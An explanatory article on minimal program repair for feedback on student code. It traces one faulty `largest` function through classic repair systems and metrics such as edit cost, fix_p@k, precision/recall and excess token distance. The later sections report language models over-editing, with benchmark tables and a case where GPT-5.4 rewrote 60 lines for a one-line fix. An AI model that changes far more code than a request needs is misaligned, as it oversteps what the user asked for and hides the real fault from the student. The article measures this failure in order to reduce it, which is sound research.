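# Minimal Fixes in Automated Feedback on Student Programs: Keeping Language Models from Over-Correcting and Under-Correcting

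## How program repair is used to give feedback on student code

An automated program repair system takes a faulty program and a criterion of correctness, and searches for a change that makes the program meet that criterion. Software engineers want such tools to reduce the time they spend debugging. In programming courses, the difference between a student's faulty program and its repaired version shows where the student went wrong. A course can turn that difference into advice for many more students than its staff could help individually.

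Since about 2022, large language models have taken over much of this work. They sometimes over-correct by rewriting working code or changing a program that was already correct. They also under-correct by leaving part of the fault in place. A minimal fix avoids both errors because it is the smallest change, under a stated measure of size, that makes a program meet its specification.

### From a submission to a piece of feedback

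In a typical introductory programming course, a student submits a short program and a server checks whether it gives the correct output for each of several test inputs. Many courses report only which tests failed. *Automated Feedback Generation for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Singh, Gulwani and Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes how students handled this feedback in MIT's introductory course and its online version. Beginners found it hard to trace a failing test to the error behind it, and many turned to the discussion board after hours of trying. They often waited hours or days for an answer, and some answers were incomplete or wrong.

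*Benchmarking Educational Program Repair* (Koutcheme, Dainese and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model can be used to repair a student's program. The system gives the model a prompt containing the exercise text and the incorrect program, perhaps with a grader's comments. The model writes one or more complete corrected programs. The system tests each one and measures how close those that pass are to the student's original. A course can then show the student the patch (the changed lines themselves), an explanation of the fault, or only a hint. Koutcheme and colleagues want the repair to stay close to the original because they expect this to make the feedback easier to understand, though they present this as an assumption and did not test it on students.

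*The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) describes an online course in which students who received feedback written by a language model reached a solution faster than students who saw only compiler messages.

### One faulty program and three repairs

Suppose an exercise asks for a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. A student submits this:

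```python
def largest(nums):
    best = 0
    for i in range(1, len(nums)):
        if nums[i] > best:
            best = nums[i]
    return best
```

The plan is sound. The program stores the largest number so far in `best` and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. But Python counts positions from 0, so the loop, which starts at position 1, skips the first number. That works only if `best` already holds the first number. Here `best` starts at 0, so on [9, 4, 7] the function skips the 9 and returns 7.

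Repair A changes the starting value. Programmers usually write such a change as a diff, a listing that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign:

```diff
-    best = 0
+    best = nums[0]
```

Repair B keeps the starting value and starts the loop at position 0, changing `range(1, len(nums))` to `range(0, len(nums))`. Repair C replaces the whole body with code that checks whether the list is empty and then returns `max(nums)`, Python's built-in function for the task. The table traces all four programs on two lists.

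| Program | Values of `best` on [9, 4, 7] | Result | Values of `best` on [-5, -2, -9] | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0, 4, 7 | 7, wrong | 0, 0, 0 | 0, wrong |
| Repair A | 9, 9, 9 | 9, right | -5, -2, -2 | -2, right |
| Repair B | 0, 9, 9, 9 | 9, right | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, wrong |
| Repair C | no loop | 9, right | no loop | -2, right |

B is the smallest edit. It replaces a single token (the smallest unit of program text, such as a name, a number or a bracket), while A adds three, `nums` and a pair of brackets. Yet B works only when the largest number is zero or more. If every number in the list is negative, none exceeds the starting value of 0, so the function returns 0, which is not in the list. If the course's tests contain no such list, B passes them all, and a system that picks the smallest passing repair will give it to the student. Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022),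 in their survey of program repair, call patches that pass the tests at hand but fail others "overfitting". They treat this as the key technical challenge of the field, since a set of tests never fully describes the intended behaviour.

C is correct for every list the exercise allows, but it discards the loop, the comparison and the running best, which are everything the student wrote. It also guards against an empty list, which the exercise rules out. A student who receives C gets a correct program but does not learn why the old one failed. *Search, Align, and Repair* (Wang, Singh and Su, 2017) avoids complete rewrites because they might send a student in an entirely different direction. Most teachers would presumably choose A.

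Repair tools often compare programs by their syntax trees instead of their text. A syntax tree stores a program as nested parts. For example, a function might contain an assignment, a loop and a return statement, and the loop might contain an `if`, and so on down to single names and numbers. Two programs that differ only in spacing have the same tree.

### How a language model returns its repair

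A model can return either the whole edited program or only the changed part, which ordinary software then merges into the original. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the same small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on several output formats and compared its pass rates (the share of tasks on which the edited program passed all tests, with one attempt each) across five general code-editing benchmarks. The model reached 57.1% when it wrote whole programs, but only 14.1% with diffs that locate each change by line number, because models are bad at producing exact line numbers. It reached 54.4% with diffs that quote the surrounding lines instead, and 57.3% when it rewrote the whole function containing the change.

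Whole-program output is therefore the easy choice for accuracy, but it uses more tokens and raises the risk of unintended changes, since the model has to copy out every unchanged line. Cheng and colleagues' function-sized format reduces both problems on long files, but it doesn't help with a beginner's exercise like `largest`, where the function is the whole program.

### How earlier systems looked for small repairs

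Before language models, repair systems for student code built a preference for small repairs into their search. The system by Singh and colleagues requires the instructor to provide a reference solution, meaning a correct program for the exercise, and an "error model", a list of rewriting rules for mistakes that students tend to make. One rule might allow `range(a, b)` to become `range(a+1, b)`. The system applies each rule wherever it fits. At each such place, the program can either keep the student's expression or use the changed one, which counts as one correction. In the paper's worked example, a function that computes the derivative of a polynomial, three rules produce 32 candidate programs. The error models in the experiments produce more than 10^12 candidates for some exercises, too many to try one by one.

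A constraint solver finds a candidate that agrees with the reference solution on every input up to a fixed size, then looks for one with fewer changes, and repeats until none exists. On the derivative exercise, it compared candidates with the reference solution on more than 65,000 inputs, while the course itself used ten tests. The student in the example learned that the program needed three changes, with the line and the replacement for each, though the instructor could choose to reveal less.

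Across thousands of submissions, most from the MIT courses, the system corrected 65% of incorrect attempts in about ten seconds each, though the rate for individual exercises ranged from 31% to 85%. Many of the failures were conceptual errors that no local rule can fix. On one exercise, 260 of 541 incorrect attempts relied on a Python function that finds only the first occurrence of a value in a list. The system also looks for the fewest corrections only among those the instructor thought of. For `largest`, a rule that replaces a starting value of 0 with the first element yields repair A. With only a rule for loop bounds, the system would reach repair B and reject it as soon as its inputs included a list of negative numbers, and the student would get no feedback.

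*Automated Clustering and Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger, 2018) describes Clara, a tool first posted in 2016 that does not need the instructor's rules. Clara instead uses the thousands of correct submissions that a large online course already holds. It groups them into clusters of programs whose loops have the same structure and whose variables take the same values in the same order on the test inputs. Given an incorrect attempt, Clara works out which expressions from a cluster would give each of the student's variables the right values, and how much each replacement would change the syntax tree. An optimisation program then chooses the compatible set of replacements with the smallest total change, and the smallest result over all clusters becomes the repair. A cluster of correct solutions to `largest` that begin with `best = nums[0]`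 and loop from position 1 leads to repair A. Repair C has no loop, so Clara could never propose it to this student.

Clara repaired 97.4% of 4,293 incorrect attempts at three exercises from MIT's online course, while a faster, weaker version of Singh and colleagues' system repaired 19.3% of the same attempts. Clara's figure can include wholesale replacements, because whenever some correct submission has the same loop structure, Clara can delete all the student's variables and put in the correct ones. Gulwani and colleagues therefore also examined the size and quality of the repairs. In 68% of repairs, the changes were less than 0.3 times the size of the program's syntax tree. Of 100 repairs they inspected by hand, 72 were the smallest and most natural, and 9 more included one change too many. Another 11 were correct but departed from what the student was trying to do, even though Clara minimises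 its edits. In the remaining 8, the student's idea was unclear.

Sarfgen, Wang and colleagues' system, also draws on correct submissions, and it adds a step to remove unnecessary changes. It keeps only the correct programs whose sequence of loops and branches matches the student's exactly, and takes the five with the closest syntax trees. It renames the variables in each to match the student's, pairs up the statements, and lists the differences. Many of these are harmless, such as another way of writing the same condition, so Sarfgen tries subsets of the differences on the student's program and keeps the smallest one that makes it work. On 17 C# exercises from a Microsoft online course and a coding site, it repaired 4,311 of 4,806 incorrect submissions (89.7%) in under two seconds on average, and no fix changed more than three lines.

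The result still depends on the tests. Suppose the closest correct version of `largest` starts from `nums[0]` and loops from position 0, and the student's program does neither. These two changes are repairs A and B, and either one alone gives 9 for [9, 4, 7]. Only a test with all-negative numbers distinguishes them.

All three systems fail to give some students feedback. Clara and Sarfgen need a correct program of similar structure. A new course has no correct programs yet, and a student's unusual program may not match any that exist. Wang and colleagues counted 337 different control-flow structures among the correct submissions to a chessboard-printing exercise, and Sarfgen's rate dropped to 70.9% on that exercise. Sarfgen also did worse on longer programs, finding minimal fixes for close to 90% of those under 20 lines but only a little over half of those approaching 40. Singh and colleagues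 excluded submissions with syntax errors, which removed 5,047 of 10,985 on one exercise. Sarfgen's evaluation also ignored such submissions, and Clara gives no feedback on them.

Gao and colleagues argue more generally that novices' code is hard to repair because most repair tools assume a program that is almost correct, as a professional's usually is but a beginner's often is not. They suggest that a partial repair, one that makes a few more tests pass, may suit teaching better than a complete one. An earlier tool called ITSP took a similar approach, offering partial repairs as hints. It repaired 57% of 661 incorrect C programs, according to the summary in *CREF* (2024).

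### What changed with language models

A language model processes a program as text, so it can work on code with syntax errors such as a missing colon, and it needs neither an error model nor a collection of correct submissions. In *Repairing Bugs in Python Assignments Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Cambronero and colleagues (2022) describe MMAPR, an early system based on OpenAI's Codex. They tested it on 286 student programs from an introductory course in India that contained both syntax and logic errors. MMAPR repaired 86.7% of them, and 96.5% when the prompt also included other students' mistakes with their corrections. A combination of the best earlier syntax and logic repair tools fixed 67.1%. MMAPR's patches were also smaller, averaging about 31 token edits compared with 42.5 for the combined tools.

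The fixes were small partly because of how MMAPR uses Codex. For syntax errors, it gives Codex only the part of the program containing the error, and when several candidates pass all the tests, it returns the one with the fewest token edits. Even so, in one of the paper's examples, Codex fixed the student's input handling and a mistyped comparison but also moved two duplicated stretches of code into a new function, which the student had not asked for and the tests did not require.

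Later models extended the approach to languages with much less training data, such as OCaml. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (Zhang, Pientka and Si, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on real faulty OCaml programs from a second-year course at McGill University. The best three fully repaired between 67% and 72% of 50 programs with logic errors, given only the exercise text and the faulty code.

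The freedom that lets a language model repair almost any program also lets it replace the student's approach. Clara and Sarfgen could not give repair C to a student who had written a loop, because they only considered correct programs with the same loops. A language model can produce C as easily as A, and `max(nums)` may well have appeared more often in its training data. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, tested three OpenAI models (gpt-5-nano, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.1) on faulty submissions by seven users of the competition site Codeforces, and compared each model's repair with the fix the same person eventually made. The models tended to change more lines than the person had, and in some cases wrote an entirely new solution. The users were experienced competitors rather than beginners, but they had written the faulty programs themselves.

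## What makes a fix minimal, and how its size is measured

A claim that a model changed too much of a program needs a standard for how much would have been enough. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), or PDB, a collection of faulty programs for testing how precisely language models repair code, contains a formal one. It counts line edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces a single line. Let P be the faulty program, E a set of line edits and U the set of tests. The minimal corrections of P are then the solutions of

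```text
minimise |E|   subject to   apply(E, P) passes every test in U
```

where |E| is the number of edits in the set and apply(E, P) is the program that results from making them.

### The smallest edit that passes the tests

For `largest`, suppose U contains the lists [9, 4, 7] and [-5, -2, -9]. The submitted program fails on both, so it needs at least one edit, and repair A makes only one. Changing the last line from `return best` to `return max(nums)` is also a single line edit, and it gives the right answer for every non-empty list. The loop still runs, but its result is unused. By the definition above, this edit is as minimal as repair A, which is why the formula gives a set of solutions that may contain more than one.

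The solutions also change with the tests. If U contains only [9, 4, 7], repair B becomes a minimal correction too. How often a wrong repair passes depends on who wrote the tests. To estimate this rate for PDB, its developers took 216 model repairs that passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference solution, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site, whose online judge rejected four (1.85%). PDB's tests came from programming contests, whose organisers write them to catch wrong solutions. Repairs like B will probably pass more often in a course that checks an exercise with only a handful of lists.

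The minimal fix also depends on the specification. If the function had to return `None` for an empty list, repair A would be wrong because it crashes on that input, and repair C, which checks for an empty list, would be correct. The smallest change similar to A would then be `best = nums[0] if nums else None`, which is still one line but adds seven tokens instead of three.

Even when the tests and the unit of measurement stay the same, two equally small repairs can differ in how much they disturb the program. In *Qlose*, D'Antoni, Samanta and Singh give the example of an exercise that asks whether a character `c` occurs in a string `s` at or before position `k`. The student's loop stops one position early because its condition is `j<k` instead of `j<=k`. Correcting that condition makes all three tests pass. But every test searches for a question mark, so replacing the comparison `s[j]==c`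 with `c=='?'` also makes them pass. Each repair replaces one expression with another of the same size, so counting changes cannot distinguish them.

Qlose, the repair tool they built, therefore also measures how much a fix changes the program's behaviour. It runs the old and new programs on the tests that both pass and counts the steps at which the current line or the value of any variable differs, plus any difference in the number of steps. The correct fix scores 0, and the question-mark fix scores 8 because it returns on the first pass through the loop, where the student's program needed four.

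This distance can favour a repair that a teacher would not choose. The submitted version of `largest` already returns the right answer on [5, 3, 7], with `best` taking the values 0, 3 and 7. Repair A changes these values to 5, 5 and 7, whereas `return max(nums)` leaves them unchanged. By this distance, the edit that ignores the student's loop is therefore closer to the student's program than repair A is.

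### Characters, tokens, lines and tree nodes

A line edit is a coarse unit. The table gives the size of each of the three one-line edits to `largest` in four units, counting each insertion, deletion or substitution as one.

| Unit | Repair A | Repair B | `return max(nums)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Syntax-tree nodes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tokens | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Characters | 6 | 1 | 8 |

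With the finer units, A beats the edit to the last line instead of tying with it, and B's lead over both grows.

Each unit for measuring the size of a fix has drawbacks. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023) measures fixes in characters, so changing a long variable name counts as a larger fix than making the same change to a short one. Tokens avoid this, but renaming a variable still counts as one edit for each place it occurs. Lines match what a person reads in a diff, but a changed bracket counts as much as a rewritten formula. Tree nodes ignore layout, though few readers could work out a tree distance by eye.

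Across many repairs, the choice of unit matters less than these examples suggest. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured 1,123 correct repairs by tokens, lines and syntax trees. The token measure had a rank correlation of about 0.91 with each of the other two, and all three ranked the models in the same order. The unit matters most when a system chooses among several small candidate fixes for one student, as with A and B.

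Researchers usually divide the raw count by the program's length so that they can average over programs of different lengths. Beginners' programs are short, so their scores look high. One changed line gives a score of 1/6 in `largest` but 1/30 in a thirty-line program, so a threshold for "too much" that suits short programs will not suit long ones.

### Edit cost and the fix_p@k score

The simplest normalised measure is the edit cost of Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, who train models to make precise repairs. For a faulty program X and a repaired program Y′,

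```text
edit cost(X, Y') = D(X, Y') / |X|
```

where D is the edit distance in lines and |X| is the number of lines in the faulty program. To apply it to repair C, we need C's exact text:

```python
def largest(nums):
    if not nums:
        return None
    return max(nums)
```

Repair C keeps only the first of the student's six lines. Turning the other five into C's remaining three takes three substitutions and two deletions, so C's size is 5/6, or about 0.83. Repairs A and B each have a size of 1/6, or about 0.17. A long rewrite can have a size greater than 1, because there is no limit on how many lines a model may insert.

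An edit cost of 0.83 is excessive only if a smaller repair would have worked. Ke and colleagues therefore compare it with the cost of a known repair Y. A model's repair meets their criterion, with tolerance p, if it passes all the tests and

```text
edit cost(X, Y') / edit cost(X, Y) ≤ p
```

They report results for p = 1, 1.5 and 2. With A as the known repair, C has a ratio of 5 and fails at every tolerance. A repair that combined A and B would have a ratio of 2 and pass only at p = 2. The program's length cancels out of the ratio, which depends only on how many lines each repair changes. When the known repair changes one line, every ratio is a whole number, so p = 1.5 accepts the same repairs as p = 1.

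Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, Ke and colleagues draw n repairs and count the number c that meet the criterion. The score fix_p@k is the probability that at least one of k repairs, picked at random from the n, is among those c:

```text
fix_p@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)
```

If 3 of 10 repairs are both correct and small enough, fix_p@1 is 0.3 and fix_p@5 is about 0.92. The same formula gives the ordinary pass rate, pass@k, when c counts every repair that passes the tests. The gap between pass@1 and fix_1@1 is the share of repairs that passed the tests but changed more lines than the known repair.

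Under weak tests, B has a ratio of 1 and counts as a perfect fix. Under any tests, `return max(nums)` does too, because the ratio depends on how many lines changed, not on which ones.

### Precision and recall for individual faults

A single ratio cannot describe a repair that fixes one fault, misses another and rewrites a healthy line on the way. PDB separates these with two scores borrowed from information retrieval. Suppose a program has k faults. Let E_i be the known edits for fault i, and Ê the complete set of the model's edits. Let F_i be 1 if the model's edits for fault i work, and 0 if they don't. Then

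```text
precision = (F_1·|E_1| + ... + F_k·|E_k|) / |Ê|
recall    = (F_1 + ... + F_k) / k
```

Precision is the share of edited lines that needed editing, and recall is the share of faults that the model fixed. Suppose a program has two one-line faults, and a model corrects one, misses the other and rewrites two correct lines. Only one of its three edited lines needed editing, so its precision is 1/3, and its recall is 1/2. A test suite would show only that the program still fails.

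The difficult step is finding F_i when the finished program still contains other faults. The scoring software pairs each known edit with the model's edits nearest to it. It looks first for an identical edit at the same place. If there is none, it looks for a model edit that covers the start of the known one, then for one with overlapping lines before and after it, and finally for the same edit elsewhere in the program. It then applies the model's edit for fault i and the known repair for every other fault, and runs the tests on the resulting program. A model therefore gets credit for a correct fix even if it failed elsewhere.

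If A is the known repair, repair C works but makes five edits where one is enough, so its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1. Repair B edits the line after the one A edits, and the lines around the two edits overlap, so the software can pair them. B passes weak tests and scores 1 on both precision and recall, but it fails and scores 0 on both if the tests include an all-negative list.

Strict precision would punish a reasonable repair that happens to need more lines than the known one. One such repair to `largest` starts `best` at `None`, begins the loop at position 0, and changes the condition to `if best is None or nums[i] > best`. It edits three adjacent lines, and the program fails if any of the three reverts. Its strict precision is only 1/3. PDB therefore allows a tolerance ε. In place of |E_i|, the formula credits the smaller of two numbers:

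```text
min( number of the model's edited lines that the fix needs,  |E_i| + ε )
```

The software finds the first number by trying shorter and shorter stretches of the model's edit until it reaches the shortest that still passes the tests. With ε = 2, the setting for single-line faults, the three-line repair gets full precision. A model that added two lines of needless checks to repair A would still score 1/3, because one of its three lines is enough. Repair C can get credit for at most three of its five lines, and probably for only one, since `return max(nums)` works by itself.

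Both scores still assume that a correct fix will be in roughly the same place as the known repair. The edit to the last line of `largest` shares no following lines with repair A, so the pairing would probably miss it, and a correct program would score 0 on both measures. To measure how common such errors are, PDB's developers inspected 240 repairs by hand, some passing the tests and some failing. In 16.5% of the passing cases with imperfect scores, recall was below 1 although the program worked. About 70% of these came from heavy editing that made the pairing fail, and 20% from faults with more than one minimal fix. Most of the rest came from faults that interfered with each other.

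Precision can also show where the tests are unreliable. The four repairs that LeetCode's judge rejected had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for those it accepted. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a large rewrite does leave more room for errors that the tests miss.

### Excess token distance

Zhu and colleagues measure size in tokens, and subtract the size of the known repair where Ke and colleagues divide by it. They insert one or two small faults into correct Python functions, so that undoing the insertion is a known repair. Before counting, they remove comments and formatting and keep only the body of each function. For two bodies X and Y, d(X, Y) is the token edit distance divided by the number of tokens in the longer one. With P for the faulty program, G for the known repair and M for the model's repair, the excess distance is

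```text
excess(M) = d(M, P) − d(G, P)
```

Zero means that the model changed as much code as the known repair did, though it may have made a different change.

The body of `largest` has 32 tokens. Repair A adds three, so d = 3/35, about 0.09, and its excess is 0 by definition. Turning the student's body into C's eleven tokens takes 29 edits, since the two share little beyond a few brackets and names. That gives d = 29/32, about 0.91, and an excess of 0.82. For B, d = 1/32, about 0.03, and the excess is −0.05. A negative excess means that the repair is smaller than the known one. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on minimal repairs, and in one group of its correct repairs that they examined, 21.3% were smaller than the known repair. Some of these may be neater solutions, but an incorrect repair like B would also be counted among them if it passed the tests.

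Half of the known repairs in their benchmark change a single token, and none changes more than two lines. Their average distance is 0.017, in functions averaging 110 tokens. Repair A's distance is five times larger, mostly because `largest` is so short.

Zhu and colleagues also tried CodeBLEU, which compares programs by the short token sequences they share and some of their structure. In one pair of correct repairs, OpenAI's o4-mini made the smaller change but renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU scored GPT-4.1's repair as the smaller edit because it left longer stretches of text intact, whereas token distance scored o4-mini's as smaller.

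The average of any size measure depends on which repairs it includes. A model that returns the faulty program unchanged has a distance of zero, so Zhu and colleagues average only over repairs that pass the tests. A weak model may then have a low average because the few faults it can fix are easy ones. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* handles this by reporting several distances, including one over all the generated programs and one over only the correct ones.

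### ROUGE and closeness to the student's program

All the scores so far that judge excess need a known repair, and a real student's program does not come with one. Research on teaching often measures closeness to the student's own code instead. Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas (2025), in *Direct Repair Optimization*, call a repair high-quality if it is correct and close to the student's incorrect program, and they measure closeness with ROUGE, a family of scores that researchers developed for judging automatic summaries. The variant in the group's 2024 benchmark, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has length L and the texts have m and n tokens, the usual balanced version of the score is

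```text
ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)
```

This equals 1 − (m + n − 2L)/(m + n), where m + n − 2L is the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other. ROUGE-L is therefore a rescaled token edit distance in which a substitution counts as two edits and identical texts score 1. Over the tokens of the body, repair A scores 0.96, B 0.97 and C 0.19.

For their benchmark, Koutcheme and colleagues turn this into rouge@k. They generate up to ten repairs of each student program and give every repair that fails a test a score of 0. They then take the best score in each possible selection of k repairs and average these best scores. Without the zero, a model could get the highest score by returning the student's faulty code unchanged.

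The preference for ROUGE comes from a comparison with human corrections in *Evaluating Distance Measures for Program Repair* (Koutcheme, Sarsa and colleagues, 2023). Five experts corrected more than a thousand faulty student programs from ten Python exercises at Dublin City University. The researchers then tested which measure was best at picking the expert's correction out of a pool of candidates. ROUGE did better than the sequence and tree edit distances that earlier repair tools had used. The researchers were concerned that a traditional distance might favour a repair further from what the student meant.

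Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Excision Score* against a different use of ROUGE, comparing a model's edit with a reference edit. Suppose a document has a long part that should stay and a short part that should change. If the model replaces the short part with something completely wrong, its output still shares the long part with the reference. As the long part grows, ROUGE and similar scores approach their maximum, however wrong the edit is. The paper cites an earlier test of updating facts in text, where copying the input unchanged scored 77.4 out of 100 on ROUGE.

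The problem is easy to reproduce with `largest`. Compared with repair A, the student's uncorrected program has a ROUGE-L score of 0.96, and repair B has 0.93. Both programs are wrong, but the unrepaired one scores higher. To avoid this, Gruzinov and colleagues align the original, the reference and the model's version, remove everything that all three share, and compare what remains. On a benchmark of faulty Python functions, the resulting score correlated with test results better than ROUGE-style measures did. Its correlation was 12% higher than that of the closest competitor and more than 21% higher than that of BLEU, a standard score for machine translation.

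The two groups are less opposed than they seem, because they answer different questions. Counting the shared code shows how much of the student's program survived, but it obscures whether the model made the right change.

### Added cognitive complexity

A short edit can still make a program harder to follow, for example by adding a condition inside a loop. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report added cognitive complexity, which is the complexity of the model's repair minus that of the known repair. The score comes from SonarSource, a company that makes tools for checking code, and Campbell explains its rules in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*. Each structure that breaks the top-to-bottom flow of the code adds one point, plus one more for each level of nesting. Shorthand that condenses several lines into a readable one adds nothing.

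In `largest`, the loop adds 1 and the `if` inside it adds 2, for a total of 3. Repairs A and B leave this total unchanged. Repair C has a single `if` outside any loop and scores 1, so its added complexity is −2. This counts as an improvement even though the repair replaces everything the student wrote. The measure is useful for spotting extra checks and branches, but it doesn't detect when a simpler program has replaced the student's.

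The next table puts the main scores side by side, with A as the known repair and tests that contain no all-negative list.

| Measure | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit cost | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Lines changed, relative to the known repair | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Precision, without tolerance | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Excess token distance | 0 | −0.05 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L against the student's program | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
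| Added cognitive complexity | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Repair B, the only wrong one, does at least as well as A on every row.

### Whether people agree with the scores

Zhu and colleagues checked their measures against human judgment. Three people with five to ten years of software development experience compared the same 100 pairs of repairs, choosing which repair in each pair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original program. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same faulty program and passed all its tests. The annotators did not know which models had written the repairs or how the repairs had scored.

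Choosing between two repairs by excess distance matched the majority of annotators in 94.8% of pairs for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness, excluding pairs where the annotators reached no decision. Choosing by added cognitive complexity matched the majority in only 72.7% and 69.2% of pairs, excluding undecided pairs and pairs where both repairs were equally complex. The annotators mostly agreed with each other, choosing unanimously in 77 pairs for ease of review and 89 for faithfulness.

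This is good evidence that, of two working repairs, developers see the one with less excess distance as more faithful. But a large edit isn't necessarily bad. One annotator separately examined 100 correct repairs with high excess distance and judged that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. The evidence also doesn't cover beginners. The annotators were experienced developers whom the researchers knew personally, and the programs were correct functions with small faults inserted. A student might find a different repair easier to understand.

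Human ratings also support PDB's precision metric. Programmers with more than five years of Python experience rated repairs from 1 to 5 for how targeted they were and how well they kept the program's intent, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with precision.

### Three cases that size does not settle

A fix that changes a single token can depend on one of the hardest ideas in a first programming course. Suppose a student stores a grid as a list of rows and calls `copy(grid)` before changing some cells. The copy is a new list, but it contains the same rows, so the original grid changes too. The fix is `deepcopy(grid)`, which copies the rows as well. PDB's developers list the reverse change, from `deepcopy` to `copy`, among the standard faults that software-testing tools insert. Every measure in this section would rate the fix as about as small as a fix can be, but to understand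 it, the student has to learn how Python shares objects between lists.

Other fixes change many lines but are trivial. Suppose ten correct lines of a fifteen-line program should run only if the input is valid, but the student forgot the condition. The repair adds one `if` line and indents the ten lines beneath it. That makes eleven line edits and an edit cost of 11/15, or 0.73, which is nearly as high as repair C's. A syntax-tree distance would count only the new `if` and its condition, because the ten statements haven't changed. The ratio in fix_p@k also works well here because the known repair has the same eleven edits. Without a known repair for comparison, edit cost would wrongly mark the fix as a rewrite.

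In the last case, the student's approach cannot work. For example, an exercise may ask for the smallest number of coins that make up a given amount, and many students always take the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, this gives three coins (4 + 1 + 1), but two are enough (3 + 3). Adjusting a bound or a starting value won't help, because the program has to compare several combinations and the student's loop tries only one. A minimal correction still exists, since the formal definition allows a repair to replace every line, but that correction will not be small. Singh and colleagues had the same difficulty with the students who relied on a function that finds only the first occurrence of a value.

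Benchmarks that insert small faults into correct programs, such as PDB and the one by Zhu and colleagues, exclude this case by design, because every program in them starts a few edits away from a correct one. *Automated Feedback Generation for Competition-Level Code* (2022), which describes a repair tool called Clef, addresses it more directly. Clef's developers computed the tree edit distance from each faulty program to the nearest correct one in their database and divided it by the size of the faulty program. They expected programs with a higher ratio to be harder to repair and to need larger repairs.

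They also used a standard that works even when no small fix exists. A repair by Clef counts as high-quality if it changes less of the program than the user's own eventual correction did. For the coin exercise, a tool could replace most of the loop and still meet this standard if the student's own correction replaced even more. Researchers can apply this test to old submissions that include the student's final version, but a tool can't use it while giving feedback because the student hasn't written the correction yet.

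## Over-editing: rewriting more of a faulty program than the fault requires

A model over-edits when it changes much more of a program than the fault requires. The student who wrote `largest` needs only a new starting value. But a student whose coin-changing program always takes the largest coin needs a different algorithm, so replacing most of the loop is appropriate.

### Larger edits that are not over-edits

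A repair can change more than the known one and still contain nothing unnecessary. The three-line repair to `largest` that starts `best` at `None` is a different fix rather than an over-edit, because it needs all three lines. If a model makes repair A and also adds a line that raises an error when `nums` is not a list, it changes only two lines but still over-edits, because the function returns the right answer for every list the exercise allows without the added line.

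Undoing a model's changes one at a time does not catch every case of over-editing. If the model replaces a student's loop with a recursive function, the new lines depend on each other, and undoing any one of them breaks the program. The only sign of over-editing is then that a much smaller repair exists.

Whether a rewrite is excessive also depends on the request. If a student asks for a shorter version of `largest`, or the exercise is about built-in functions, repair C is a good answer. In *WebCompass* (2026), which tests models on code for web pages, the models' median patches ranged from 646 to 1,976 changed lines when the task was to add or rework features, and from 16 to 19 when it was to repair a defect. Because the task affects the size of an edit, Zhu and colleagues study only local repairs and exclude new features and refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what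 it does.

### Small inserted faults and a plain request to fix them

Zhu and colleagues published the most direct test of over-editing in September 2026. They took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests, and inserted one fault into 232 of the solutions and two into the other 168. The faults are small changes from a fixed list, such as turning `<` into `<=` or `range(n)` into `range(n+1)`, and the researchers kept a program only if it then failed its tests. The functions average ten lines, about as short as a beginner's, but they rely heavily on library calls. Only 2 of the 568 inserted faults change a variable's starting value, as the fault in `largest` does.

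Each model received the task description, the faulty function and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." Its standing instructions were not to change the function's signature, default arguments or docstring (the description at the top), but they did not mention the size of the edit. Zhu and colleagues tested 50 settings, counting a model with and without reasoning (intermediate steps written before the answer) as two. On average, 81.5% of the repairs passed all the tests, and the passing repairs had an excess token distance of 0.195. The table shows seven of the models with reasoning turned on.

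| Model | Repairs that passed | Excess token distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.39 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 3.83 |

In a function of average length, GPT-5.5's excess of 0.30 means at least 33 token edits beyond the known repair, which usually needed one or two. Its repairs also added about one point of complexity each, the same as adding one `if` statement outside any loop.

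Zhu and colleagues stress that a high pass rate can hide large edits. GPT-5.5 passed almost as often as Kimi K2.6, but with twice the excess editing. Across the whole table, though, the models that changed the least mostly passed the most, so rewriting more did not make a correct repair more likely on these problems. OpenAI's models improved from one release to the next, while Claude Opus 4.7 changed slightly more than Opus 4.6 had (0.06).

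Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models a function whose loop boundary was off by one, five times each. Changing a single line fixed it, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The new code checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve, and it passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

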